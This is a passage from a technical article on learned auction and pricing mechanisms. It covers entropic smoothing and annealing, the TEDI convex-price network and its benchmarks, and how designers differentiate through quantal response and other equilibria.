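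Changing β also changes the objective. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), which studies how advertisers with limited budgets should scale their bids, notes that its iterates don't minimise any single smoothed objective until the annealing ends. Its solver also sets the temperature from the spread of the current scores. Because those scores depend on the bids, the full gradient includes a ∇β term, which the solver leaves out. The paper shows that this omission changes the solver's path but not its final answer. That argument relies on the smoothed problem being convex. A seller's revenue generally isn't concave in prices, so the argument doesn't cover a mechanism designer who drops the ∇β term.

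Annealing doesn't guarantee the best price either, as an example from Hertrich and colleagues shows. Buyers' values have density 1.5 from 0 to 0.483 and from 0.817 to 1, and density zero between those ranges. Exact revenue has two peaks, 0.167 at a price of 0.333 and 0.225 at a price of 0.817. At β = 5 the smoothed revenue curve has a single peak, at a price of about 0.54. If β then rises slowly, this peak moves down to about 0.49 by β = 9. By β = 10 the curve has two peaks, and the seller is on the slope of the lower-priced one. Further annealing takes the price to 0.333, where revenue is 26% below the maximum. Starting from a price of 0.6 with a high β would have led to the better peak.

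Hertrich and colleagues suggest a larger menu as a possible fix for bad local optima, because they prove that sufficiently large menus are connected by paths along which revenue barely falls. However, for one good and a permitted revenue drop of 0.1, their theorem requires 160,000 options. In practice, training from several starting prices and keeping the best result takes less computation.

### From training to deployment

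A designer who expects agents to maximise utility exactly should judge a mechanism by its revenue under exact choice, because smoothed revenue can be higher or lower. In the table of best prices, smoothed revenue is 0.498 at β = 1, while exact revenue is 0. At β = 10, smoothed revenue is 0.533 and exact revenue is 0.633.

*DiffAuction* handles this by periodically running the exact auction on 16,384 held-out value profiles and keeping the version with the highest revenue. It also reports revenue from the configurations the auction actually selects. Ma and colleagues likewise validate ten times during training and keep the best model.

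Outside economics, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains decision trees with soft branches and then replaces these with hard ones. The gap can be large: a tree trained at a fixed temperature of 100 scored 46.9% on a classification test before hardening and 27.1% after. Annealing the temperature to 0.01 brought the two scores close together, but starting at too high a temperature could hurt performance.

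Exact choice at deployment also restores truthfulness. Suppose the seller's software asks the buyer for a value and then draws the outcome from the softmax rule. With β = 10 and a price of 0.633, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 gets it 84% of the time by telling the truth and 98% of the time by reporting 1, so exaggerating raises the buyer's expected utility by 0.022. The gain from lying cannot exceed the agent's loss from softmax choice, so it is also at most (log K)/β. But Curry and colleagues warn that a violation of truthfulness that is small in utility may change bids by much more.

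If the software instead picks the outcome with the highest reported utility, and prices don't depend on the buyer's own report, a truthful report gets the buyer its favourite outcome at those prices. The smoothing used in training can therefore reduce the seller's revenue, but it can't make the final mechanism untruthful. Ma and colleagues prove their mechanisms truthful in this way, without any condition on β.

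The guarantee requires finding the buyer's favourite option accurately. In *BundleFlow*, Wang and colleagues estimate a bidder's value for a lottery over bundles at test time, and their claim of truthfulness depends on those estimates being accurate. Ma and colleagues run 5,000 steps of gradient ascent for each type, which finds the buyer's best utility to within 10⁻⁶. They report that the resulting error in the designer's utility is below 10⁻³.

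The second number can be much larger than the first because, under exact choice, a small price change can switch a buyer between nearly tied options. For a single good with values and quantities between 0 and 1, Ma and colleagues prove that if two convex price schedules differ by at most δ, the quantities bought differ by at most √(2δ) on average over uniformly distributed values. Under this bound, a price error of 10⁻⁶ could move quantities by about 10⁻³ on average.

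Hertrich and colleagues use a discount to protect the seller from such errors. If rounding the menu's lotteries lowers the buyer's utility by at most ε, the seller cuts every price by a fraction √ε. Expensive options get the largest cuts, so no buyer switches to an option whose original price was more than √ε lower. The seller loses at most 2√ε in total, or two cents on an item worth up to a dollar when ε is 0.0001.

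## How well does this gradient learn auctions and price menus?

Ma and colleagues built the covariance identity into a system called TEDI and tested it on simulated auctions in which the designer knows how types are distributed. TEDI beats nearly every truthful learning method it was tested against, often by a wide margin. However, some of those methods earn less than a seller who prices each good separately. The architecture of TEDI's network also accounts for much of the gain. All the truthful systems in the comparison are built on some kind of menu.

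### Why a menu is truthful

A buyer who chooses from a menu has no reason to lie about their value, because their report doesn't affect the prices. Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 faces a price of 0.5, and software buys on the buyer's behalf whenever the reported value is above 0.5. Reporting 0.6 changes nothing, and reporting 0.4 loses a purchase that would have left the buyer 0.3 better off. With several buyers, each buyer's prices may depend on the others' reports, as in a second-price auction, where every bidder faces a price equal to the highest rival bid.

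Conversely, every truthful mechanism works like a menu. When the other buyers' reports are fixed, each outcome a buyer could get has only one price. If an outcome had two prices, a buyer due to pay the higher one would submit whatever report leads to the lower one. The outcomes and their prices therefore form a menu, and truthfulness means that each type gets its favourite item on it.

A short argument shows why the designer can also make these prices convex at no cost, as Ma and colleagues prove. Let U(t) be the utility that a buyer of type t gets from the original list, and reprice every outcome x at

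p(x) = max over t of [t·x − U(t)].

The price p(x) is a maximum of linear functions of x, so it is convex. No outcome gives type s more than U(s), because p(x) is at least s·x − U(s). The outcome that type s chose under the old prices still costs the same, because any other type t could also have bought it, so U(t) is at least the utility t would have got from it. For a single item priced at 0.5, the new price is 0.5x, so a 40% chance of the item costs 0.20, and buyers still choose either the whole item or nothing.

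### Finite menus and their unused entries

The early systems RochetNet (2017) and MenuNet (2019) learn an explicit list of outcomes and prices for one buyer. GemNet (2024) handles several buyers with a network that produces such a list for each buyer from the other buyers' reports. All three train through a softmax over the buyer's choice, and their menus are short enough to compute the exact gradient, including the response term, without sampling.

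Lists have a training problem that the gradient makes visible. For one buyer type, the derivative of expected revenue with respect to the price of entry k is

P(k)·[1 − β(p_k − R)],

where R is the seller's average revenue from that type. The whole expression is proportional to P(k), so an entry that no type is likely to pick hardly moves. At β = 16, where Ma and colleagues start their single-buyer menus, a buyer picks an entry worth 0.5 less than the favourite about 3,000 times less often than the favourite. Such entries may never become useful. Lottery-AMA, the system in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, typically starts with 4,096 random allocations, and very few of them are still in use at the end of training.

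### When the auctioneer makes the choice

Lottery-AMA puts the softmax somewhere else. It learns an *affine maximiser auction*, in which bidders report values and the auctioneer picks the allocation A with the highest score

Σ w_i·v_i(A) + λ(A).

The weights w_i favour some bidders over others, and the *boost* λ(A) favours some allocations. Each bidder pays for the score it costs everyone else:

payment of i = (1/w_i)·{max over A of [Σ w_l·v_l(A) + λ(A)] − [Σ w_l·v_l(A*) + λ(A*)]},

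where both sums leave out bidder i, and A* is the chosen allocation. Subtract this from v_i(A*), and bidder i's utility is the full score of A*, divided by w_i, minus a term that i's report can't change. A truthful report therefore makes the auctioneer maximise exactly what the bidder wants maximised.

In an auction with one item, equal weights, and a boost of 0.5 for keeping the item, a bidder with value 0.8 beats a bidder with value 0.6 and pays 0.6. If the second bidder's value were 0.4, the first would pay 0.5. This is a second-price auction with a reserve price equal to the boost.

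In training, a softmax replaces the auctioneer's maximum. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) computes the partition function by summing over a list of candidate allocations, and uses their softmax-weighted mixture in place of the best one. The auction framework of Jeunen and colleagues at Amazon also uses a softmax in effect, because picking the highest Gumbel-perturbed bid score is equivalent to drawing the winner from a softmax over bidders.

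The formula for an affine maximiser looks the same as the buyer's softmax, but β is purely a training device because nobody's behaviour is noisy. The partition function is also harder to compute. It factors into one Z per buyer when buyers choose independently from their own menus, but an auctioneer assigning scarce goods needs a single Z over all joint allocations, because a good given to one bidder is unavailable to the others. With three bidders and ten single items, there are 4¹⁰ joint allocations, about a million, before counting lotteries.

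When there is only one bidder, the two kinds of softmax coincide, and Lottery-AMA reduces to RochetNet.

### TEDI's network and training loop

TEDI ("Truthful, Expressive, and Dimension-Insensitive approach") sets prices with a network f instead of a listed menu. The network takes any outcome x in the cube [0, 1]^m, together with the other buyers' types, and returns a number. The price of x is f(x) − f(0).

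The network has to be convex in the outcome x, and Ma and colleagues designed the Partial GroupMax Network so that it always is. The first layer computes linear functions of x, which are then divided into groups, and only the largest value in each group is kept. Later layers add these maxima together using positive weights, and may repeat the grouping. Maxima and positively weighted sums of convex functions are convex, so every layer's output is convex in x. A second, ordinary network takes the rivals' types as input and generates the weights, which lets prices vary with those types in any continuous way. Ma and colleagues prove that the design can approximate any function that is convex in x and continuous overall.

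For one buyer and ten goods, the standard configuration has 26 groups of 32 linear functions. The price is a positively weighted sum of the maximum from each group. Training replaces each maximum with a smooth approximation, because an ordinary maximum passes its gradient to only one of its inputs.

The training loop combines techniques from the earlier sections. It stores two choices for each sampled type. Each update passes a batch of these pairs to the paired estimator, adjusts the network's weights, and then moves the choices a few Langevin steps towards the new softmax distribution. β rises on a schedule during training, and exact choice replaces the softmax afterwards.

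Menus and convex prices are compact for different mechanisms. Selling ten goods separately at 1 each takes 1,024 menu entries but only one linear price function. Selling all ten as a single bundle at price P takes one menu entry, but ten linear pieces when written as the convex price P·max_j x_j. TEDI can easily handle both convex prices, whereas a menu for separate prices becomes too large to be practical once there are many goods.

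### The simulated auctions

Ma and colleagues tested TEDI on goods that the seller can copy, such as digital ones. Some settings have a one-time cost of 1 to produce a good, and others have a cost of 0.5 per copy. Buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, equally likely to be 0 or 1, or correlated across buyers. The table gives the designer's expected utility, which is revenue minus costs. "Finite menu" means MenuNet for one buyer and GemNet for several, and "one bundle" means selling all the goods together at a single optimised price.

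| Buyers, goods | Values | Cost | TEDI | Finite menu | Lottery-AMA | Separate sales | One bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | uniform | none | 3.462 | 3.447 | – | 2.500 | 3.448 |
| 1, 10 | 0 or 1 | none | 4.913 | 4.057 | – | 5.000 | 3.306 |
| 3, 2 | uniform | 1 once | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0 |
| 3, 10 | uniform | 1 once | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.205 | 1.302 | 0.362 |
| 3, 20 | uniform | 1 once | 3.844 | 2.533 | 2.519 | 2.602 | 2.572 |
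| 3, 30 | uniform | 1 once | 5.877 | 5.202 | 5.129 | 3.906 | 5.331 |
| 3, 10 | uniform | 0.5 per copy | 2.199 | 1.285 | 0.309 | 1.875 | 0.471 |
| 3, 20 | uniform | 0.5 per copy | 4.661 | 1.846 | 0.491 | 3.750 | 0.665 |
| 3, 30 | uniform | 0.5 per copy | 7.188 | 2.165 | 0.398 | 5.622 | 0.814 |
| 3, 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 once | 5.809 | 1.331 | 1.812 | 6.251 | 0 |
| 3, 10 | correlated | 1 once | 2.240 | 1.789 | 1.702 | 1.498 | 1.403 |
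| 3, 10 | correlated | 0.5 per copy | 1.410 | 0.635 | 0.229 | 1.189 | 0.332 |
| 10, 10 | uniform | 0.5 per copy | 7.314 | 4.683 | below 0 | 6.254 | 1.575 |

TEDI has the highest figure in 10 of the 13 settings, and it beats the other truthful learning methods in 12. (The text of the paper gives 9 of 12 and 10 of 12. Those counts fit the table if we drop the ten-buyer column and count a stripped-down version of TEDI as a rival.)

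GemNet beats TEDI by about 2.5% on the smallest problem, which has two goods. TEDI's other two losses are to separate sales, in cases where values are 0 or 1 and no mechanism could do better than separate sales. With one buyer, separate prices of 1 collect all of the buyer's value. With three buyers and a production cost of 1, separate sales collect all of the total value minus cost, which averages 0.625 per good, or 6.25 for ten goods. TEDI falls 1.7% short of the maximum in one case and 7% short in the other.

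### What the margins mean

TEDI's lead over finite menus depends on how much the seller gains by letting buyers assemble their own bundles. With one buyer and no copying cost, the gain is small. A single bundle of all the goods earns 3.448, and TEDI earns 3.462. In the full version of their paper, Ma and colleagues also report results for twenty goods, where TEDI, MenuNet and the single bundle all earn between 7.524 and 7.527. With a copying cost, the seller loses money by including a good that the buyer values at 0.2, so the right bundle differs from buyer to buyer. Thirty goods allow more than a billion bundles, while GemNet's menus had about 2,100 entries.

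GemNet's 2.165 is still a strange result, since separate sales earn 5.622. Ma and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at selling nothing, which earns exactly 0 and so beats a random menu that loses money on every copy. In three settings GemNet did learn to sell nothing, and they tried new random seeds until it earned something. They also tuned its hyperparameters, so the baseline had a fair chance. But because GemNet earns less than separate sales, earning 3.3 times as much as GemNet is little evidence that TEDI is close to the best possible mechanism.

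A better benchmark in these settings is a two-part tariff, an entry fee plus a price per good, which the baselines don't include. When the only cost is 0.5 per copy, the buyers don't affect one another, so the seller faces three identical one-buyer problems. Suppose the seller charges each buyer 1.66 to enter and then 0.60 for each good they choose from the thirty. A buyer enters if their total surplus on the goods they value above 0.60 is at least 1.66, which happens about 87% of the time. Those who enter buy about 12.5 goods on average, and the seller makes 0.10 on each. Including the entry fee, the expected profit is about 2.5 per buyer, or 7.6 for all three, which is 5% more than TEDI earns.

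| Goods (3 buyers, 0.5 per copy) | TEDI | Two-part tariff, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.66 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 7.19 | 7.6 |

TEDI's network can express this tariff, because the convex price 0.6·Σx_j + 1.66·max_j x_j leads buyers to the same purchases and a single group of 32 linear functions can compute the maximum over thirty goods. The shortfall must therefore come from training or smoothing. It also grows with the number of goods, which counts against the claim that TEDI is insensitive to dimension. But TEDI matched the tariff at ten goods and came within 5% of it at thirty, though no one specified an entry fee in advance.

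TEDI earns close to the optimal revenue where the optimum is known. For one buyer and two goods with uniform values, it earns 0.5482, compared with 0.5491 for the optimal auction on the same test data. With forty goods, each valued at 0 or 1, it earns 19.64 out of a possible 20, while MenuNet earns 13.70.

RegretNet is missing from the table because it isn't truthful. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) separates methods that search within a family of mechanisms with known properties from those that let a network approximate the mechanism directly. RegretNet is one of the latter, and it penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests it earned 9.30 where TEDI earned 5.88, but its regret was 0.31. RegretNet has to search for a bidder's most profitable misreport, and An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems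 in Differentiable Social Choice* that a weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism can look truthful in training and fail against a bidder who searches harder. With one buyer and ten uniform goods, RegretNet had a regret of only 0.003 but earned 3.519, more than the 3.475 of the auction that theorists conjecture to be optimal.

The experiments needed a moderate amount of computation. Ma and colleagues ran them all on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, and scaled the baselines to use roughly similar amounts of computation.

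| Method (3 buyers) | Seconds, 10 goods | Seconds, 30 goods |
|---|---|---|
| TEDI | 1,731 | 2,965 |
| GemNet | 1,025 | 6,505 |
| Lottery-AMA | 708 | 2,837 |
| RegretNet | 8,793 | 9,023 |

### How much the gradient contributes

Ma and colleagues tested two kinds of changes to TEDI. One version keeps the price network but replaces the continuum with a list of outcomes (416 for ten goods) and trains through an ordinary softmax. The other versions keep the sampled gradient and the Langevin chains but replace the network. PICNN is an older convex network, PMA takes a single maximum over linear functions, and MLP is an ordinary network with no convexity guarantee. The table shows four settings, all with ten goods.

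| Version | 1 buyer, uniform | 1 buyer, 0 or 1 | 3 buyers, uniform, 1 once | 3 buyers, uniform, 0.5 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TEDI | 3.462 | 4.913 | 1.729 | 2.199 |
| Listed outcomes | 3.429 | 3.493 | 1.422 | 0 |
| PICNN | 3.453 | 4.726 | 0.980 | 2.034 |
| PMA | 2.487 | 4.962 | 0.898 | 1.842 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate sales, for comparison | 2.500 | 5.000 | 1.302 | 1.875 |

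Full TEDI, PICNN, PMA and MLP all train on the sampled covariance gradient, but their results range from nothing to the highest of any version, so the covariance identity isn't enough on its own. With a shared production cost, the choice of network matters more than the continuum, since the listed version beats both PICNN and PMA. Prices there must respond to the rivals' reports, because whether a good is worth producing depends on everyone's demand. With a copying cost, the continuum matters more, since the listed version sells nothing while PICNN and PMA still earn at least 1.8.

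The listed version doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient either, because it drops both the sampled estimator and the continuum of outcomes. It uses the exact gradient, with no sampling noise or Langevin error, so its gradient is, if anything, better than TEDI's. The identity's contribution is to make training over a continuum possible, where the exact gradient can't be computed by summing over outcomes.

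The networks' expressiveness doesn't fully explain the differences. For one buyer with uniform values, PMA earns 2.487, almost exactly what selling the items separately earns. Ma and colleagues suspect that PMA's incomplete architecture leads it to learn a linear price. But PMA has 208 linear functions, and the single-bundle price P·max_j x_j needs only ten and would earn 3.448, so PMA could have represented a much better price than the one it learned.

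The same is true of MenuNet in the setting with 0-or-1 values, where it earns 4.06 out of 5. Its 832 entries can't cover all 1,024 bundles, but this explains at most 0.19 of the 0.94 shortfall, and training accounts for the rest. A menu of that size could leave out 192 of the five-good bundles and price everything else at 1 per good. A buyer who wanted a missing bundle would buy four of the five goods, and the seller would lose 1. This would happen with 192 buyers in 1,024, so revenue would be 4.81.

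TEDI's main advantage probably comes from how its network learns. Each buyer's choice adjusts weights that set prices across a whole region of outcomes, so what the network learns about one bundle carries over to neighbouring bundles, whereas a menu entry is updated only by the buyers who might pick it. The gradient allows the designer to use such a network. Properly separating the network's effect from the gradient's would require training the same network with a different estimator, such as the pathwise one, and nobody has published that comparison for these auctions.

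### One unit and several bidders

TEDI can't sell a single painting to one of several bidders. Each buyer chooses independently from its own prices, so nothing prevents two of them from choosing the same item. A network could learn to quote each bidder the highest rival bid, as a second-price auction does, but the quotes would have to be exact. If the bids are 0.80 and 0.79 and every quote is 0.02 too low, both bidders buy. GemNet has the same problem and adjusts its prices after training with a mixed-integer linear program, a slow but exact kind of optimisation.

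A softer remedy is to penalize the designer for overselling. In the full version of their paper, Ma and colleagues test something close to this on reverse auctions, where one buyer wants one unit each of several goods from three sellers and gets no benefit from extra units. With 20 indivisible goods, TEDI earns the buyer 11.15, compared with 10.63 for buying each good separately, 10.01 for Lottery-AMA and 8.81 for GemNet. This differs from overselling because an extra unit is only wasteful for the buyer, while a seller with one painting can't deliver two.

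Affine maximisers avoid the difficulty because the auctioneer chooses only among feasible allocations. The covariance identity carries over with the auctioneer's score in place of the agents' utilities. Apart from any bidder weights, only the boost λ in that score depends on θ, so the response term is β·Cov(u0, ∇λ), with the covariance taken over allocations drawn from the softmax. Bidder i's payment also includes the best score without bidder i. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of this maximum is ∇λ at the allocation that achieves it, with no covariance term.

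Ma's Neural Affine Maximizer (NAM, 2026) replaces the list of allocations with a boost function, represented by neural networks, over the whole outcome space. One reason for this is that finite menus tend to produce deterministic auctions even when lotteries would earn more. With two bidders and two items, NAM produced a randomised truthful auction that earns 2.4% more than the known optimal deterministic one. In larger tests, with up to 10 bidders or 30 items, its auctions also earned more than those from existing methods, with a comparable amount of computation.

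Ensuring feasibility restricts the mechanisms to a narrower family. In the two-good setting, Lottery-AMA earned 0.221, less than separate sales, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the limits of affine maximisers. Replacing the list with a function removes the limit imposed by the list, but not the limits of affine maximisers.

Revenue from small learned auctions can now be compared with an upper bound on what any truthful auction could earn. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) finds such bounds by training a network on the dual problem, where every valid solution is one. With uniform values, the bound is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items. So if NAM's 2.4% gain was also measured on uniform values, NAM's revenue can't exceed GemNet's by more than 1.8%. The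 bounds also confirm that RegretNet's revenue can exceed what any truthful auction could earn.

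## What changes when agents respond to one another?

TEDI's buyers choose separately, and no buyer's utility depends on what the others pick. For many goods, utility does depend on other people's choices. A messaging device is useless to someone whose friends don't own one, and a shortcut is worth less to a driver when other drivers take it. A price change then affects each agent both directly and through the others' responses. The covariance identity for independent agents captures only the direct effect.

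### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to games. Each player chooses at random, and is more likely to take actions with higher expected utility given the other players' choice probabilities. The players are in a *quantal response equilibrium* when each one correctly expects the others' choice probabilities and applies the softmax rule to the resulting expected utilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one such equilibrium exists, and that as β grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

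Suppose a seller offers a messaging device to two buyers at price p. The device is worth nothing alone and 1 if the other buyer has one too, and neither buyer sees the other's decision. Write θ = −p. Buying pays θ + q, where q is the probability that the other buys, and walking away pays 0. The buyers are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ + q))).

At β = 2 and a price of 0.50, the solution is q = 0.5. Each buyer's expected gain from buying is zero, so each buys with probability one half.

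### Differentiating the fixed point

Holding the other buyer's probability fixed, the usual covariance gives dq/dθ = β·q(1 − q) = 0.5. But if the price falls by one cent, each buyer becomes half a percentage point more likely to buy, which makes the device more attractive to the other buyer and adds another quarter of a point, then an eighth, and so on. The sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.0. Differentiating both sides of the equilibrium condition gets there in one step:

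dq/dθ = β·q(1 − q)·(1 + dq/dθ),

so dq/dθ = 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.0. Solving the equilibrium again at a price of 0.49 confirms it, since q rises to 0.510.

The seller's revenue per buyer is p·q, and its slope in the price is q − p·dq/dθ. At a price of 0.50, the slope with the feedback is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0, and this is the best price. If the seller ignores the feedback, the slope there appears to be 0.25. A seller who follows the slope calculated this way ends up at a price of about 0.72 and earns 0.218 per buyer instead of 0.250.

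With more agents and more actions, stack all the choice probabilities into one vector x and write the softmax rules as x = S(x, θ). Differentiating gives

(I − ∂S/∂x)·dx/dθ = ∂S/∂θ.

The right-hand side is the response with everyone else held fixed. The matrix ∂S/∂x shows how each agent's probabilities change when another's do. For the two buyers, the matrix on the left has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. If the seller gives only one buyer a discount, the right-hand side is (0.5, 0) and the solution is (0.67, 0.33), so a third of the extra sales come from the buyer who got no discount.

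A designer can handle thousands of parameters by solving a single linear system. Let g be the gradient of the designer's objective with respect to x. After solving (I − ∂S/∂x)ᵀλ = g for λ, the designer computes λᵀ ∂S/∂θ, which gives the objective's response, through x, to every parameter.

The response term in the covariance identity is still Σ βᵢ·Cov(u0, ·), but the second argument is now the total derivative of agent i's utility, including the part that comes through the other agents' probabilities. The linear system gives this total derivative, but it is harder to estimate from samples, and the paired estimator is no longer unbiased. Suppose the feedback factor is 0.5, and a noisy estimate of it comes out as 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but the resulting values of dq/dθ are 0.33 and 3, which average 1.67 instead of 1.0.

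### Tipping

At β = 4 and a price of 0.50, the feedback factor β·q(1 − q) reaches 1. Each round of responses is as large as the last, so the series 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum and the linear system has no solution. The buyers' response to an actual price change is still finite, but disproportionately large. Cutting the price by a tenth of a cent raises the chance of a purchase from 50% to 59%.

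When β is above 4, one price can have several equilibria. At β = 5 and a price of 0.50 there are three, with purchase probabilities of 0.145, 0.5 and 0.855. The middle one is unstable because a small rise in one buyer's probability produces a larger rise in the other's. The seller earns 0.43 per buyer at the high equilibrium and 0.07 at the low one.

The three equilibria coexist for prices between 0.469 and 0.531. If the market is at the high equilibrium and the price rises above 0.531, the purchase probability drops from 0.72 to 0.11, and returning the price to 0.53 doesn't restore it. The seller has to cut the price below 0.469, where the probability jumps from 0.28 to 0.89.

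Suppose a seller who ignores the feedback starts at the high equilibrium. The apparent slope is positive up to 0.531, so the seller raises the price until the market collapses. At the low equilibrium the apparent slope is negative, so the seller cuts the price until the market recovers, then starts raising it again, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. With the full gradient and small steps, the price settles at about 0.502. That is about three cents below the point of collapse, and the gradient describes only the equilibrium the agents are currently in, so one oversized step can still make the market collapse.

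Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, showed more generally that logit models with a desire to conform have multiple equilibria once social interactions exceed a threshold. Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, derive a threshold for a large network of humans and machines who play a game with almost the same payoffs as the two buyers' game. The equilibrium is unique if β times each agent's share of connections is below 4. The 4 comes from the logistic curve, whose slope is never more than β/4. Below the threshold, each round of responses shrinks the difference between any two candidate equilibria, so there can be only one.

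Crowding, by contrast, weakens the response to a uniform price. If the device is worth less when the other buyer has one, so that the payoff from buying is θ − q with θ = 0.5, the response at β = 2 is 0.33 instead of 0.5. Above β = 4 there are again three equilibria, and in two of them one buyer usually buys and the other usually doesn't.

McKelvey and Palfrey's limit is one way to choose among equilibria. In almost every game, following the softmax equilibrium as β increases from zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium. For the two buyers, both buying and neither buying are Nash equilibria at any price between 0 and 1. The path leads to both buying if the price is below 0.50 and to neither buying if it is above. A designer who anneals β at a fixed price follows this path, but real buyers in a market that has already collapsed may not.

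### Why menus avoid the problem

In the menu mechanisms of the last section, no buyer's utility depends on what the others choose, so ∂S/∂x is zero and the correction disappears. Truthful reporting is also a *dominant* strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, so the designer can simulate truthful buyers without working out what they expect of one another. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that work on learned auctions has concentrated on truthful ones.

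A posted price alone isn't enough for the messaging device, but the seller can remove the feedback between buyers by making each buyer's payment depend on what the other does. The price is c if the other buyer doesn't buy and c + 1 if the other does. The net payoff from buying is then −c in either case, so a buyer doesn't need to guess what the other will do. At β = 5 the best c is about −0.35, so a lone buyer receives 0.35 for taking a useless device, and two buyers pay 0.65 each. The purchase probability is 0.852 and revenue is 0.43 per buyer, the same as at the best uniform price, but there is only one equilibrium and no sudden drop in demand at a price of 0.531. Revenue is the same because the average payment at any given purchase probability is identical under the two schemes.

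Designers can't always use a truthful mechanism. Sellers of online advertising often use first-price auctions, in which the best bid depends on how rivals bid. Ho and colleagues note that theorists' usual argument for considering only truthful mechanisms doesn't hold in some settings, such as when bidders face constraints that depend on their types.

### Learning through an equilibrium

Two overlapping groups of researchers applied the fixed-point derivative to softmax agents in 2022. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ensure a single equilibrium by restricting the mechanism. They use a matrix C to record the costs that agents' actions impose on one another, and prove that the equilibrium is unique at any sharpness if C + Cᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. Their algorithm searches only among tolls and subsidies that meet this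 condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two buyers fail it at every β but still have a unique equilibrium when β is below 4.

In one of their examples, four rovers on a circle each want to swap places with the rover opposite. They all go straight and collide in the middle until the designed costs make them circle counterclockwise. In the other, three drone delivery companies serve nine areas of Austin. Without intervention, they serve almost only their home areas, but service becomes nearly equal across all nine as the designer is allowed larger tolls and subsidies. Yu and colleagues replace the matrix inverse with a pseudoinverse for numerical stability. This is harmless when C passes their test, because the matrix then always has an inverse. For the two buyers at β = 4, however, the pseudoinverse gives dq/dθ = 0 where the true slope is infinite.

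*Relationship Design for Socially-Aware Behavior in Static Games* (Chen, Bayiz and colleagues, 2022) allows several equilibria. The designer chooses how much weight each driver gives to other drivers' delays, and the solver restarts from random points to find different equilibria. An optimistic version of the algorithm improves the best equilibrium it can find, and a pessimistic version improves the worst. The paper tests both on three cars choosing between two lanes, and then on the same road with an ambulance whose delay counts eight times as much. The cars learned to give way to the ambulance and to put negative weight on one another's delays, because cars that obstruct each other leave more room for it. The pessimistic version sometimes missed the worst equilibrium, and the only remedy Chen and colleagues offer is more restarts, which take more time.

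In both papers the linear system has one row for each action of each agent, which gives at most 27 rows in these examples. A bidder in a combinatorial auction has far too many actions to list.

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, avoid solving a system during design. They assume that agents play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains more than a small amount, here 0.01, by disobeying. A game can have many of these, but they form a convex set, and exactly one of them has the highest entropy. Thoma and colleagues take that one as the agents' response. A neural network trained in advance predicts it from the payoffs, and the designer differentiates through the frozen network. (The agents here are near-exact maximisers, so the softmax rule and its covariance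 play no part.)

Thoma and colleagues used one such *differentiable equilibrium block* for three tasks, on two-player games with between 2 and 16 actions each: designing contracts for workers whose effort the employer can't observe, finding payoffs that produce a target pattern of play, and setting taxes that spread jobs across machines. The block overstated the gains from the contracts and taxes. The learned contracts raised the employer's utility by 0.25 on average according to the block, but by 0.05 when an exact solver computed the equilibria, and the solver found that only 52% of contracts left the employer no worse off. The taxes shortened the longest machine schedule by 0.34 according to the block and by 0.10 according to the solver. Thoma and colleagues think that the designer's network may be exploiting the block's mistakes, and suggest continuing to train the block on the games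 that the designer proposes. The contracts held up better when players had to decide whether to obey before hearing their recommendation, with the gain falling only from 0.33 to 0.20. The taxes did worse under that assumption, shortening the schedule by 0.21 according to the block and by 0.05 according to the solver.

Ho and colleagues handle continuous bids with a method close to the derivation that added a small amount of the designer's utility to an agent's. They compute the bidders' equilibrium, add a small multiple δ of the designer's objective to each bidder's own, compute the equilibrium again, and divide the change by δ. This avoids inverting a matrix. For the two device buyers at β = 2, suppose the designer wants as many sales as possible. Setting δ = 0.01 raises each purchase probability by about 0.01, so expected sales rise by about 0.02. Dividing by δ gives 2.0, the correct gradient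 of expected sales in θ.

This works only if the agents' influence on one another is reciprocal. Suppose the first buyer wants to match the second, but the second wants to avoid the first, and the designer cares only about selling to the second. At β = 2, with both buying half the time, a discount for the first buyer drives the second away, and the true slope is −0.2. The nudge gives +0.2 because it measures how the second buyer's purchases affect the first, not how the first buyer's affect the second. Ho and colleagues correct this by constructing an auxiliary game in which the influences are reversed, using only differences in the bidders' own utilities. With N bidders, reaching a gradient of size ε then takes on the order of N²/ε² gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms, compared with N/ε² in the reciprocal case.

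Their convergence theorem assumes that the bidding game has a unique equilibrium, which auctions often lack. In practice they start from an ordinary first-price auction with truthful bids and change the rules slowly, so that the bidders' strategies follow one branch of local equilibria. They tested auctions in which winners pay their own bids, with two bidders:

| Setting | Learned pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
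|---|---|---|
| One item, identical bidders | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| One item, one stronger bidder | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

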